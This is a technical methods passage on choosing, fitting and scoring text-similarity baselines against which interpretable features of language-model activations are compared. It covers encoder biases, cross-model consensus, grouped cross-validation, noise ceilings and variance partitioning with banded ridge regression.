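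The baseline can also have more information than the features. If people rated only the names but the encoder processes 1,200 responses per role, the ratings may add nothing even if they are informative about the concept, because the responses show how the chat model plays the role. Also reporting the comparison with the encoder given only the names would be useful, since the ratings and the baseline would then be based on the same text.

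### Common failures

Ambiguous names are the easiest problem to overlook. The word *patient* can describe a calm character or someone in hospital. An encoder gives the bare word a single vector, which may be closer to the wrong sense, while the network's responses make the intended sense clear. The features then seem to improve on the text baseline, but only because they capture the correct sense. Encoding a phrase such as "the trait of being patient" fixes this with very little extra work.

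Opposites cause a more serious problem because encoders learn from context, and opposites occur in nearly the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of *hot* and *cold*, which both describe water in otherwise identical sentences, so standard embedding models place them close together. Negation has a similar effect. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that text encoders still handle negation poorly, so an encoder may give "she never loses her temper" and "she often loses her temper" similar vectors.

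Traits and emotions are especially vulnerable because their leading components often run between opposites. If an encoder places *joy* and *sadness* close together, a baseline that relies on neighbours will predict the wrong sign for both, and even a simple feature such as "pleasant" will greatly improve the prediction.

The vectors may still contain the information needed to separate opposites. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared synonyms, antonyms and random pairs in Pythia, a family of open language models. Cosine similarity distinguished synonyms from antonyms modestly in the embedding layer and not at all in later layers, but probes (small classifiers trained on the activations) could still tell them apart. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) describes earlier work in which a light non-linear transformation of word2vec and GloVe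 vectors cleanly separated synonyms from antonyms. A baseline should therefore include a predictor that can weight the encoder's dimensions differently. Longer texts also help separate opposites, because stories about joy and sadness differ in many words besides the name of the emotion.

Wording that appears in every text makes all the concepts look more alike. For example, role descriptions might all begin "You are a character who", and trait definitions might all begin "the quality of being". If the descriptions are short, this template can make up half of each text. The idf weight removes shared words from a word-overlap baseline. For an encoder, the researcher can delete the template before encoding, or subtract the average vector over all concepts from each concept's vector, which removes the template's shared effect.

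### Removing a common direction

Even unrelated texts with no wording in common can have high cosine similarity because many encoders add nearly the same vector to every output. A well-known early correction comes from *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings* by Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), which *Representation Analysis, A Reading Path* summarises. It averages the static vectors of a sentence's words, giving less weight to frequent words:

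$$v_s = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w \in s}\frac{a}{a + p(w)}\,v_w.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the word's frequency in a large corpus and $a$ is a constant, typically between 0.0001 and 0.001. With $a = 0.001$, a word that makes up 5% of the corpus gets a weight of about 0.02, and a word that occurs once in 100,000 words gets 0.99. The method then removes the sentence vectors' first principal component from each vector, on the theory that it represents function words and other material common to all sentences.

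According to *Harbsafe-162* (2020), Arora, Liang and Ma gained about 5% from the weighting and 10% from removing the component. *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings* (2019) found errors in the mathematical justification but agreed that such a simple method is hard to beat. The method is still a good way to turn FastText vectors into a baseline for definitions.

The average cosine similarity of unrelated sentences varies widely among modern encoders. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) measured each encoder's average vector $\mu$ over 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. The encoders scale their outputs to length 1, so the average similarity of two unrelated sentences is about $\|\mu\|^2$. The length of $\mu$ is 0.85 for e5-large-instruct and 0.19 for the much smaller MiniLM-L6, which gives average similarities of about 0.72 and 0.04. A similarity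 of 0.75 would therefore be unremarkable in e5-large-instruct but very high in MiniLM-L6.

A constant offset would not affect a correlation between two tables of similarities. But the common vector does more than add a constant. If we write each embedding as $e_i = \tilde{e}_i + \mu$, then

$$e_i \cdot e_j = \tilde{e}_i \cdot \tilde{e}_j + \mu \cdot \tilde{e}_i + \mu \cdot \tilde{e}_j + \|\mu\|^2.$$

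The two middle terms raise a text's similarity to every other text if it lies further along the common direction. This may have little to do with its meaning, and it blurs the differences that the baseline needs. One correction is to subtract $\mu$ from every vector. Another is to remove only the part of each vector that lies along the unit vector $u = \mu/\|\mu\|$, which leaves a remainder $r_i$, and then rescale the remainder to length 1:

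$$r_i = e_i - (u \cdot e_i)\,u, \qquad e_i' = \frac{r_i}{\|r_i\|}.$$

Ren and colleagues tested the second correction on 38 encoders with the tasks of MMTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings. It clearly improved classification for 29 encoders and clearly worsened it for none. However, they had added encoders with large average vectors after early results suggested that these benefit most. The improvements were also small, at most 0.69 percentage points in a closer comparison of five encoders. Full whitening, which rescales all components to equal variance, lowered the scores of all five by 0.64 to 5.18 points. These tasks don't measure how well an encoder predicts neural geometry, but the results suggest a mild correction as the default.

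It is safer to estimate the common direction from unrelated text, as Ren and colleagues did, or to subtract only the average over the training concepts. If a researcher applies the 2017 method to 171 emotion texts, the first principal component may well be pleasantness, and removing it would badly weaken the baseline on the axis that the features should explain.

### Schiekiera and colleagues' three baselines

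Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) show in *From Associations to Activations* how much a result depends on the baseline. They tested how well a language model's answers in word tasks predict the geometry of its activations, using eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 frequent English nouns. The answers give a similarity score for each pair of words, and these scores take the place of interpretable features in the comparison.

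The models performed two tasks, with more than 17.5 million trials in total. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and selected the two most related to the cue. Each cue had 313 such prompts, so every other noun appeared as a candidate once. In the free-association task, the model produced five words in response to a cue, and did this 126 times per cue. Two cues have high behavioural similarity if the model tends to give the same answers to both.

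The researchers extracted each noun's activation at every layer in four contexts. The first was a set of 50 web sentences containing the noun, and they averaged the activations across these sentences. The second was the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", and the other two were the instructions for each of the two tasks. To obtain the geometry, they subtracted the mean over the vocabulary and took cosine similarities.

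They compared behaviour with three baselines. One was the cosine similarity of FastText vectors. For the second, they put each noun after "This is a" and took its vector from the last layer of BERT. The third, which they call cross-model consensus, averages the similarities from every layer of the seven other models:

$$S^X_m(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{m' \neq m}\sum_{\ell}\cos\big(e_{\ell,m'}(i),\, e_{\ell,m'}(j)\big),$$

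where $m$ is the studied model and $Z$ is the number of layers in the sum. The table gives averages over models, layers and contexts. The last two columns show what share of a noun's $k$ nearest neighbours in the activations are also among its $k$ nearest neighbours according to the predictor.

| Predictor | Correlation of pairwise similarities | Shared neighbours, $k = 5$ | Shared neighbours, $k = 200$ |
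|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | at most 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Chance | 0 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated representations of $n$ items share, on average, a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of their $k$ nearest neighbours. The chance values for neighbours follow from this result. Chance accounts for all of BERT's improvement between 5 and 200 neighbours and most of FastText's. At 5 neighbours, where chance is negligible, forced choice is only slightly ahead of both, although its correlation over all pairs is at least twice as high. Its advantage is therefore mainly in the relations between more distant words.

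BERT does worse than FastText on the correlation, even though it is the more sophisticated model. This is not very surprising, since BERT learned to fill in missing words, and this version was not trained to give similar meanings a high cosine similarity. Judging by their description of the baselines, the researchers also did not subtract BERT's average vector. A sentence encoder would be a stronger baseline, but the study doesn't include one.

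The regression tests whether behaviour adds anything to the three baselines combined. Schiekiera and colleagues split the vocabulary into 4,000 training nouns and 1,000 test nouns, and used only pairs within each group, so no test noun was used in fitting. They fitted a ridge regression on 100,000 training pairs to predict the similarity of two activations from the three baseline similarities and the two behavioural ones. On the 499,500 test pairs, the baselines alone reached a mean R² of 0.569. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised it only to 0.587.

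The increase of 0.018 is about 4% of the variance that the baselines left unexplained. On average, forced choice alone added 0.022 and free association alone added 0.002. The forced-choice gain is slightly larger than the 0.018 from both together, so the averages probably cover different sets of conditions. Forced choice helped most when the activations came from the 50 web sentences, where it added 0.159 for Gemma 2 9B. The consensus also had its weakest correlation with the studied model's similarities in that context, at 0.57 compared with about 0.80 in the others.

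The squared correlations suggest that FastText explains about 4% of the variance in pairwise similarities, BERT about 1% and forced choice about 18%. With only FastText and BERT as baselines, and no consensus, forced choice would therefore have added roughly 13 percentage points or more of explained variance. The same behavioural data can show a large gain or a very small one, depending on the baselines.

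Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures structure specific to the studied model. Their evidence is a classifier trained to identify which of the eight models a word's similarities came from. On new words, it was right 99.96% of the time with forced-choice similarities and 58.7% with free-association ones, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The answers do differ between models, but the differences that identify a model may not be the ones that improve the regression. The gain could also come from ordinary word meaning that the consensus measures imperfectly, since it gives every layer of every model equal weight. To distinguish these explanations, one could replace the studied model's forced-choice answers with another model's and see whether the gain disappears.

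The nouns also make this an easier test for text similarity than traits or emotions would, because few common nouns have a direct opposite. Schiekiera and colleagues list the restriction to frequent English nouns as a limitation of their study.

### Other language models as a baseline

The consensus is strong partly because the models learned to predict the next token from overlapping collections of text and, in this study, processed the same prompts. Averaging over roughly 250 layers also strengthens it, because quirks of individual layers and models tend to cancel out while the common structure remains.

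*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) suggests that similar geometry doesn't require the same words. The paper trained small transformers to predict the next token in artificial languages whose grammars had the same upper-level rules but different lower-level ones. It also calculated what an optimal predictor would represent. The results from the transformers and the calculation roughly agreed with each other and with measurements on real language models. If abstract structure in the data shapes the geometry, models trained on different samples of ordinary text should have a great deal in common.

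How similar different networks' representations appear depends on the measure. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the claim that networks, including those for images and for text, converge on one representation as they grow. They found that global similarity scores can rise merely because the networks have more dimensions or because researchers search more layers for the best match. After they corrected for both, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. The consensus result averages over all layers, so the search for a best match does not explain it. Even the consensus shares only about half of each noun's neighbours with the studied model, so features could still explain something that the consensus does not.

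Other language models are a debatable text baseline. They qualify in that their only input is the text, and they use no human ratings and no activations from the studied network. But their geometry isn't a measure of text similarity, since it can reflect word frequency, how names split into tokens, the word's position in the prompt and anything else that language models have in common. It can also include the features under study. If all language models place roles along an axis of warmth, their shared geometry already contains warmth, so ratings of warmth will add nothing to the baseline even though they describe the axis correctly.

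The consensus should therefore be a separate comparison. It is the right control for a claim about what one particular network represents, and it can be a demanding one. Loadings on the first component of Lu and colleagues' role vectors correlate above 0.92 across models, so another model's loadings would explain about 85% of the variance before any feature is added. A sentence encoder on the full text is the more appropriate baseline for a claim that features explain how language models in general arrange concepts.

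### Fixing the comparisons in advance

A researcher with seven possible baselines can pick whichever one the features beat. The remedy is to write down the texts, encoders, treatment of the common direction and method of averaging long texts before computing any feature results, and then to report every comparison. The encoder should do well on a current benchmark such as MMTEB. Choosing it by how well it predicts the test concepts would make the baseline look better than it is.

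The same caution applies to layers and feature lists. Gröger and colleagues show that reporting the best of $M$ scores can raise the expected result by chance alone, by an amount that grows at most as fast as $\sqrt{\log M}$. A paper that tries 40 layers and five feature lists but only one encoder has 200 feature scores, any of which could be high by chance.

Including a second sentence encoder from a different developer is sensible because a gain as small as an added R² of 0.02 may depend on the encoder. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) found essentially similar patterns with different embedding models, but it used embeddings to distinguish groups of people and kinds of words, which may be less sensitive to the choice of encoder. If two good encoders lead to different conclusions about the features, the gain is too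 fragile to support a claim about the network.

The full set of results can also show where the features' information comes from. Features that beat the bare name but not the definition probably carry little information beyond the name's meaning. If they beat the definition but not the full text, they describe something in the network's prompts or responses. If they beat the full text but not the consensus, they may capture an arrangement that language models share but the encoder lacks.

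## Fitting the baseline and scoring it on held-out concepts

Once the researcher has chosen a text and an encoder, each concept has one text vector. The researcher then needs a rule for predicting coordinates from the similarities between these vectors. The full procedure has six steps.

1. Divide the concepts into folds, which are groups that take turns as the test set.
2. Encode each concept's text, subtract the average over the training concepts and scale each vector to length 1.
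3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of concepts.
4. Compute the principal axes from the activations of the training concepts, and project all concepts onto them.
5. Predict each test concept's coordinates from its similarities to the training concepts and from their coordinates.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other folds, then compute held-out R² from all the errors together.

### Two ways to predict a coordinate

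The simplest rule is neighbour prediction, which averages the coordinates of the most similar training concepts and gives more weight to the closer ones:

$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{\sum_i s_{ti}\, y_i}{\sum_i s_{ti}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the coordinate of training concept $i$, $s_{ti}$ is its similarity to the test concept $t$, and the sums run over the nearest neighbours. Suppose the test concept is *wraith*, and the training concepts *ghost*, *leviathan* and *reviewer* have coordinates of 2, 1 and −3 and similarities to *wraith* of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.9, the similarities add up to 1.5, and the prediction is 1.9/1.5 ≈ 1.27.

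The method is old, and *Learning Neural Word Salience Scores* (2017) cites work that used nearest neighbours among word vectors to extend ratings of words' emotional meaning to unrated words. The method is easy to inspect because anyone can list the neighbours behind a prediction. But a weighted average always falls within the range of the coordinates it averages, so it pulls predictions for extreme concepts towards the middle. Negative similarities also have to be dropped because they can bring the denominator close to zero.

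Kernel ridge regression uses the same similarities but also takes into account how similar the training concepts are to each other:

$$\hat{y}_t = \bar{y} + k_t^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}(y - \bar{y}).$$

The vector $y$ holds the training coordinates and $\bar{y}$ is their average. The vector $k_t$ holds the test concept's similarity to each training concept, $K$ is the table of similarities among the training concepts, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty $\lambda$ is positive, and larger values pull every prediction towards the average.

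In the *wraith* example, suppose *ghost* and *leviathan* have a similarity of 0.7, neither resembles *reviewer*, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The formula gives the three training concepts weights of 0.44, 0.19 and 0.07, and the prediction is 0.88. If the similarity between *ghost* and *leviathan* were 0, the weights would be 0.53, 0.40 and 0.07, the same as in neighbour prediction. The weight of *leviathan* falls most because *ghost* already supplies much of the same information. The weights no longer add up to 1, and the remainder goes to the training average, which is 0 here.

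*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) shows that every ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, so kernel ridge and neighbour prediction differ only in their weights. Ridge weights can be negative, which lets a prediction go beyond the range of the training coordinates. With cosine similarity as the kernel, kernel ridge is equivalent to ordinary ridge regression on the dimensions of the text vectors, so it can learn that one direction matters more than others. This helps when an encoder places opposites such as *joy* and *sadness* close together. Neighbour prediction cannot do this, so kernel ridge should normally be the main baseline and neighbour prediction a check on it.

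Ridge regression on word vectors can predict human ratings of words well. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) used vectors derived from word associations and from text to predict ratings of German words. On the 20% of words held out from fitting, R² averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 depending on the rating. These figures are for human judgements, so they don't carry over to predicting a network's coordinates.

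### Which concepts to hold out

All vectors for one concept must be in the same fold. For example, each role in Lu and colleagues' work can have two vectors. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the baseline can score well by copying the training vector.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this sort of leak can distort results. The study reanalysed scans of people reading short passages, with one scan per sentence. Brain signals change slowly, so sentences from the same passage have similar recordings whatever they mean. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before splitting them, which put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets. With that split, a predictor based only on which sentences were near each other in time outperformed the language model GPT2-XL.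 It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the layers' scores under the two splits in the two experiments.

Even when each concept appears in only one fold, a random split can put near-synonyms in both the training and test sets. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts, each a contrast between two poles. In the model Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with the one for care versus harm. In a random ten-fold split, any given neighbour of a test concept is in the training set about 90% of the time. The baseline can then predict *warmth* by looking up *empathy*,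 without learning anything that applies to a new kind of concept. Lookup also helps predictions from features, since near-synonyms have similar ratings.

To prevent this, the researcher can hold out a whole cluster or category, such as all supernatural beings. Shirakawa and colleagues measured the effect in brain decoding, where the task is to predict a description of an image from a viewer's brain activity. Their images came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose captions form only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. They held out one cluster at a time and compared the results with a random split that had the same number of training images, so that a lower score could not simply reflect less training data.

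When a cluster was left out of training, predictions for its items moved into other clusters, and the share that identified the right cluster was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing. This happens because ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of the training targets, and targets for giraffes and airplanes do not easily combine into the target for a tennis match. In simulations with clustered data, prediction for new clusters became possible as the number of training clusters grew. A concept set with five broad groups is therefore a poor basis for claims about a sixth group.

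The choice of clusters can bias the comparison. If the clusters come from the encoder's vectors, each split removes the concepts that help the text baseline most, while the features may still have useful neighbours among the remaining concepts. The features could then win because of the clustering. Categories from an outside source, such as a dictionary's classification of nouns, avoid most of this problem. A milder option is to keep only near-synonyms together. For the traits studied by Geng and colleagues, the groups they formed from human ratings would work as folds.

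A random split suits a claim about a fixed concept set, for example that text similarity can predict the coordinates of unmeasured emotions when most emotions have been measured. A claim that the features describe how the network arranges concepts in general needs the cluster split. Both scores belong in the results, because the drop from the random split to the cluster split shows how much of each predictor's score depends on having similar concepts in the training set. If features add nothing under the random split but clearly help under the cluster split, they may capture a regularity that text similarity can reproduce only when close neighbours have been measured.

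### Tuning both sides equally

Choosing the penalty $\lambda$, the number of neighbours and similar settings on the test concepts would inflate the score. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing them with a second set of splits inside each training set. *Flattening the Connectome Spectrum* (2026) gives a typical example with data on brain connections. An outer loop holds out one of ten folds, and an inner loop compares penalties from 0.001 to 1,000 by five-fold cross-validation on the other nine. The model is then refitted to all nine with the best penalty and scored once on the held-out fold. Members of one family always share a fold, for the same reason that vectors of one concept should.

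The inner folds should be grouped the same way as the outer ones. If the test set is a whole cluster but the inner folds are random, tuning selects a penalty that works for concepts with close neighbors in the training set, and that penalty may be far too small for a new cluster. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses the same grouping in both loops, with continuous stretches of film instead of clusters.

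Studies differ on what the inner loop should optimise. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) picks the penalty with the highest correlation, while Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, picks the one with the lowest squared error. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, but the penalty mainly controls that scale. In Leutenegger's simulations, selecting by correlation often chose the smallest candidate penalty, even when the signal was strong, whereas selecting by squared error never did so for reliable measurements. Squared error is the better choice when the score is held-out R², which is also based on squared errors.

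The baseline should have the same range of penalties, folds and standardisation as the features. Leutenegger's study compared trained and untrained image networks as predictors of activity in the primary visual cortex, and fitted a baseline containing only local brightness and contrast in exactly the same way. The baseline scored higher than every network in both datasets, but it might have seemed easy to beat if it had not been tuned.

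Small changes in protocol can shift a score by as much as the gains that researchers report. In *Flattening the Connectome Spectrum*, the score on the same data was 0.543 with one kernel and 0.559 with another, and the second fell to 0.550 when averaged over folds instead of pooled. A difference of 0.016 between features and text would mean nothing if they used different kernels. Equal treatment is hardest for predictors that combine several groups of variables with a separate penalty for each. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* tries 18 penalties per group but at most 400 combinations. Two groups have 324 combinations, so they get the full grid, but three would have 5,832, so they get a coarser one.

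### Fitting the axes

Computing the principal components from all concepts lets each test concept influence the axes that define its own target. The effect may be small for the first component but can be larger for later ones, because a few unusual concepts can tilt them. It is safer to compute the mean and the axes from the training concepts alone. The target for test concept $t$ is then $u_k \cdot (v_t - \bar{v}_{\text{train}})$, where $u_k$ is the $k$-th axis, $v_t$ is the concept's activation vector and $\bar{v}_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* uses the same projection to place new activations on axes fitted to roles.

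Each fold now has its own axes, and their signs are arbitrary, so *ghost* may have a coordinate of 2 in one fold and −2 in the next. This does not affect held-out R², because each fold compares predictions and targets on the same axis, and squaring removes the sign of the error. But it would distort a correlation computed over the pooled predictions of all folds, unless the researcher first flips the axes so that their signs match across folds.

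Rotation is harder to correct. If two components have similar variance, like the second and third in Hollowell's emotion vectors, they can swap places or blend from fold to fold, so the R² for "component 2" averages over different directions. Scoring the two components together solves this if every coordinate uses the same ridge penalty. The weights on the training concepts are then the same for every coordinate, so rotating the axes rotates the targets and predictions together and leaves the total squared error unchanged.

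A researcher can also check the baseline without choosing axes, by correlating the distances between test concepts in the full activation space with the distances between their predicted positions. This can reveal structure outside the chosen components. When Geng and colleagues removed the first component from all their trait vectors, the match with human ratings fell only from 0.765 to 0.614, so much of the agreement did not depend on that component. The check should use only pairs in which both concepts are in the test set. With 20% of concepts held out, these make up about 4% of all pairs, while another 32% combine a test concept with a training concept.

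Distance-based results also depend on analysis choices. Leutenegger compared the trained and untrained networks with 28 variants of RSA on one dataset. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, the trained network was clearly ahead in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. With ridge regression, the trained network always scored higher. In the original analysis, much of the untrained network's lead came from a response pattern common to all images, and removing that pattern reduced the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Subtracting the mean made almost no difference for Geng and colleagues (0.7647 before and 0.7645 after), probably because each of their vectors was already a difference between two poles. There is still little reason to skip centring, since it takes almost no computation.

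### Combining scores over folds and coordinates

In simulations, *The out-of-sample $R^2$* found that averaging R² over folds gives values that are far too low when the folds are small and each fold's score uses only that fold's variance. Some of this bias remained with 100 observations. Adding up the squared errors from all folds before dividing gave an unbiased estimate. In the same paper's predictions of plant traits from gene activity, an R² of 0.42 had a standard error of 0.20 with 62 plants, so results for a few dozen concepts should come with wide intervals.

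Pooling the predictions and computing a correlation introduces a different bias. Suppose the predictor has learned nothing and always guesses the training average. When the test concepts have higher coordinates, the remaining concepts have a lower average, so the predictor guesses lower. If the researcher holds out one concept at a time, the correlation is exactly −1. With eight folds, Leutenegger found a correlation of −0.092 for such a predictor. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) found below-chance results on random data for nearest-neighbour models as well. Held-out R² avoids this bias because it gives this predictor a score of exactly 0.

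The next decision is how to combine the R² scores across coordinates. Suppose the first component accounts for 60% of the variance and has an R² of 0.8, and the second accounts for 10% and has an R² of 0.1.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.45 |
| Weighted by variance | (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Share of the whole geometry | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.49 |

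The last row counts the remaining 30% of the variance as unexplained. The weighted average is the better summary of how well the baseline reproduces the arrangement, and blending the two axes does not change it. The unweighted average measures how well the baseline predicts a typical component, and it depends heavily on how many components the researcher includes. The first two components of Geng and colleagues' trait vectors account for 37% and 22% of the variance, but it takes 21 components to reach 90%. An unweighted average over those 21 would mostly describe components that account for less than 2% each. Whichever summary is used, the score for each component should also be available, because a total dominated by the first component can hide a gain on the second.

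Some studies replace negative scores with zero before averaging. Feghhi and colleagues do this so that noisy measurement points don't dominate the result. This is harmless when all scores are high, but it can give useless predictors a positive average. If half the scores are 0.05 and half are −0.05, the average rises from 0 to 0.025. Differences between text and features may be about that size, so it is better to keep the negative values when comparing them.

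### Noise in the coordinates

A concept's activation vector is an average over a finite number of responses, so another sample would give slightly different coordinates. No predictor can anticipate that difference from meaning alone. To measure it, the researcher splits each concept's responses into two halves, computes a coordinate from each half on the same axis, and correlates the two sets of coordinates over concepts. The full average is more reliable than either half, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

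$$\rho = \frac{2r}{1 + r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the halves and $\rho$ is the reliability of the full average. If $r$ is 0.6, $\rho$ is 0.75. A predictor that knew every concept's true position would then reach an R² of 0.75 and a correlation of $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87.

A model's predictions can correlate with the data more strongly than the uncorrected correlation between two halves of the data, because the predictions have no sampling noise of their own. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), language models predicted which survey questions would divide people most by ideology. One model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with the results from half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other. The formula puts the limit for predicting the full sample's results at about 0.72.

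The remaining noise depends on the number of responses. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant context changes language models' accuracy on individual questions, using 20 trials with the context and 20 without. Estimates from two halves of the trials correlated at 0.73 on average for one benchmark and 0.50 for another. Concept vectors usually average over many more responses. *From Stories to Features* used 1,000 stories for each pole of a concept, and the distance between even the closest pairs of concepts was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

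The reliability estimate also depends on what differs between the two halves of the data. Geng and colleagues had their model play characters known for a trait, with up to five pairs of characters per trait. Directions for the same trait from two different pairs had a median correlation of only 0.595. From this, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.88 for the average of five pairs. Randomly splitting the responses from the same five pairs would have hidden this variation, because both halves would contain the same characters. For a claim about traits in general, the halves should contain different characters and different questions.

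A baseline that encodes the full responses can beat this limit by predicting part of the noise in the activations. If one sample of *gamer* responses happens to mention pizza often, both the activations and the text vectors reflect it. Human ratings of the word *gamer* don't share that noise. The researcher can remove the text baseline's advantage by encoding the text of one half of the responses and using it to predict the activations for the other half.

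Each component needs its own reliability estimate. If noise adds a variance of 0.5 in every direction, a component with a total variance of 60 has a reliability of 0.99, but one with a variance of 1 has a reliability of only 0.5. An R² of 0.4 on the smaller component would be close to the limit set by noise, and the method may lower that limit further.

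## Measuring what interpretable features add

Let $R^2_T$, $R^2_F$ and $R^2_{TF}$ be the held-out scores of text alone, the features alone and both together, all fitted with the same folds. Variance partitioning divides the joint score into three parts:

$$\text{added by features} = R^2_{TF} - R^2_T$$
$$\text{added by text} = R^2_{TF} - R^2_F$$
$$\text{shared} = R^2_T + R^2_F - R^2_{TF}$$

Suppose text alone scores 0.50, the features alone score 0.40, and both together score 0.56. The features then add 0.06 to text, text adds 0.16 to the features, and the two share 0.34. Neither predictor explains the remaining 0.44. If a paper reported only the features' score of 0.40, readers would not know that text alone could account for 85% of it.

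What interpretable features add, which neuroscientists call unique variance, depends on what the comparison model contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) removes a subset of SAE features from a predictor of brain activity and measures how much the score falls. The drop shows what those features add to the other SAE features. They may add much more or much less to a text encoder.

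The number of parts grows quickly with the number of groups. Three groups, such as a name, a definition and a feature list, have seven parts, and $m$ groups have $2^m - 1$, as Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*. They recommend the product measure, which gives each group one part of the joint R². *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* uses it to divide the joint R² among social, descriptive and visual features. But the product measure also divides the shared variance among the groups. If text and features measure the same thing equally well, each gets half of the joint R², even if adding the features to text barely improves prediction. Subtraction is therefore the right way to measure added R².

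### Separate penalties for text and features

The joint predictor needs a ridge penalty for each group of variables. Banded ridge regression finds the weights $w_T$ and $w_F$ that minimise

$$\|y - X_Tw_T - X_Fw_F\|^2 + \alpha_T\|w_T\|^2 + \alpha_F\|w_F\|^2,$$

where $X_T$ holds the text vectors, $X_F$ holds the feature scores, and $\alpha_T$ and $\alpha_F$ are the two penalties. Ordinary ridge regression uses one penalty for both.

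Using a single penalty for both text and ratings makes the result depend on arbitrary choices of scale. Suppose each concept has a text vector of length 1 and 50 ratings, each standardised to a variance of 1. The squared length is then about 50 for the ratings and 1 for the text vector. A penalty strong enough to stop the ratings from overfitting shrinks the text's contribution almost to zero. If we instead standardise each of the text vector's 1,000 dimensions, its squared length becomes about 1,000 and the ratings are at a disadvantage. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* lists other reasons for separate penalties, including differences in sparsity, in predictive power and in how strongly the variables within a group correlate.

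Banded ridge is easy to run with ordinary software. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* divides each group by the square root of its penalty, joins the groups and fits a ridge regression with a penalty of 1. In kernel ridge regression, this amounts to adding two similarity tables:

$$K = \frac{1}{\alpha_T}K_T + \frac{1}{\alpha_F}K_F.$$

The inner cross-validation loop chooses both penalties. Dupré la Tour and colleagues provide a Python package for this, Himalaya. The tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* works through an example with two groups of features. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) used Himalaya to combine interpretable features with a model's embeddings.

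Banded ridge can also effectively drop a group of features by giving it a very large penalty, so useless features should do little harm. But Feghhi and colleagues note that a group may improve prediction on the validation data used to set the penalties and then worsen it on the test data.

Stacking is an alternative that Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2023) propose in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*. It fits a separate ridge regression to each group and then averages the predictions:

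$$\hat{y} = a\,\hat{y}_T + (1-a)\,\hat{y}_F, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The weight $a$ comes from predictions on held-out parts of the training data. Lin and colleagues found that, with large feature sets and high-quality brain scans, stacking did at least as well as the best single group, while joining the groups under one penalty often did worse.

However, stacking can understate what features add. Suppose a coordinate is the sum of two unrelated quantities with equal variance, and text predicts one perfectly while the features predict the other perfectly. Each alone gives an R² of 0.50, and a regression on both gives an R² of 1. Stacking has to average the two predictions, so it reaches only 0.75. The estimated added R² would then be 0.25 instead of 0.50, and the estimated shared part would be 0.25 instead of 0. Banded ridge is therefore the better main analysis, with stacking as a check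 when the joint fit scores below text alone.

### Negative parts

Any of the three parts can be negative because each is a difference between scores rather than a variance. For example, if the joint score is 0.48 and the text score is 0.50, the features' added R² is −0.02. Lin and colleagues attribute such results to having too little data for the number of variables, to noise, or to confounds that interact with the regression. A small negative value suggests that the features added no information the regression could use.

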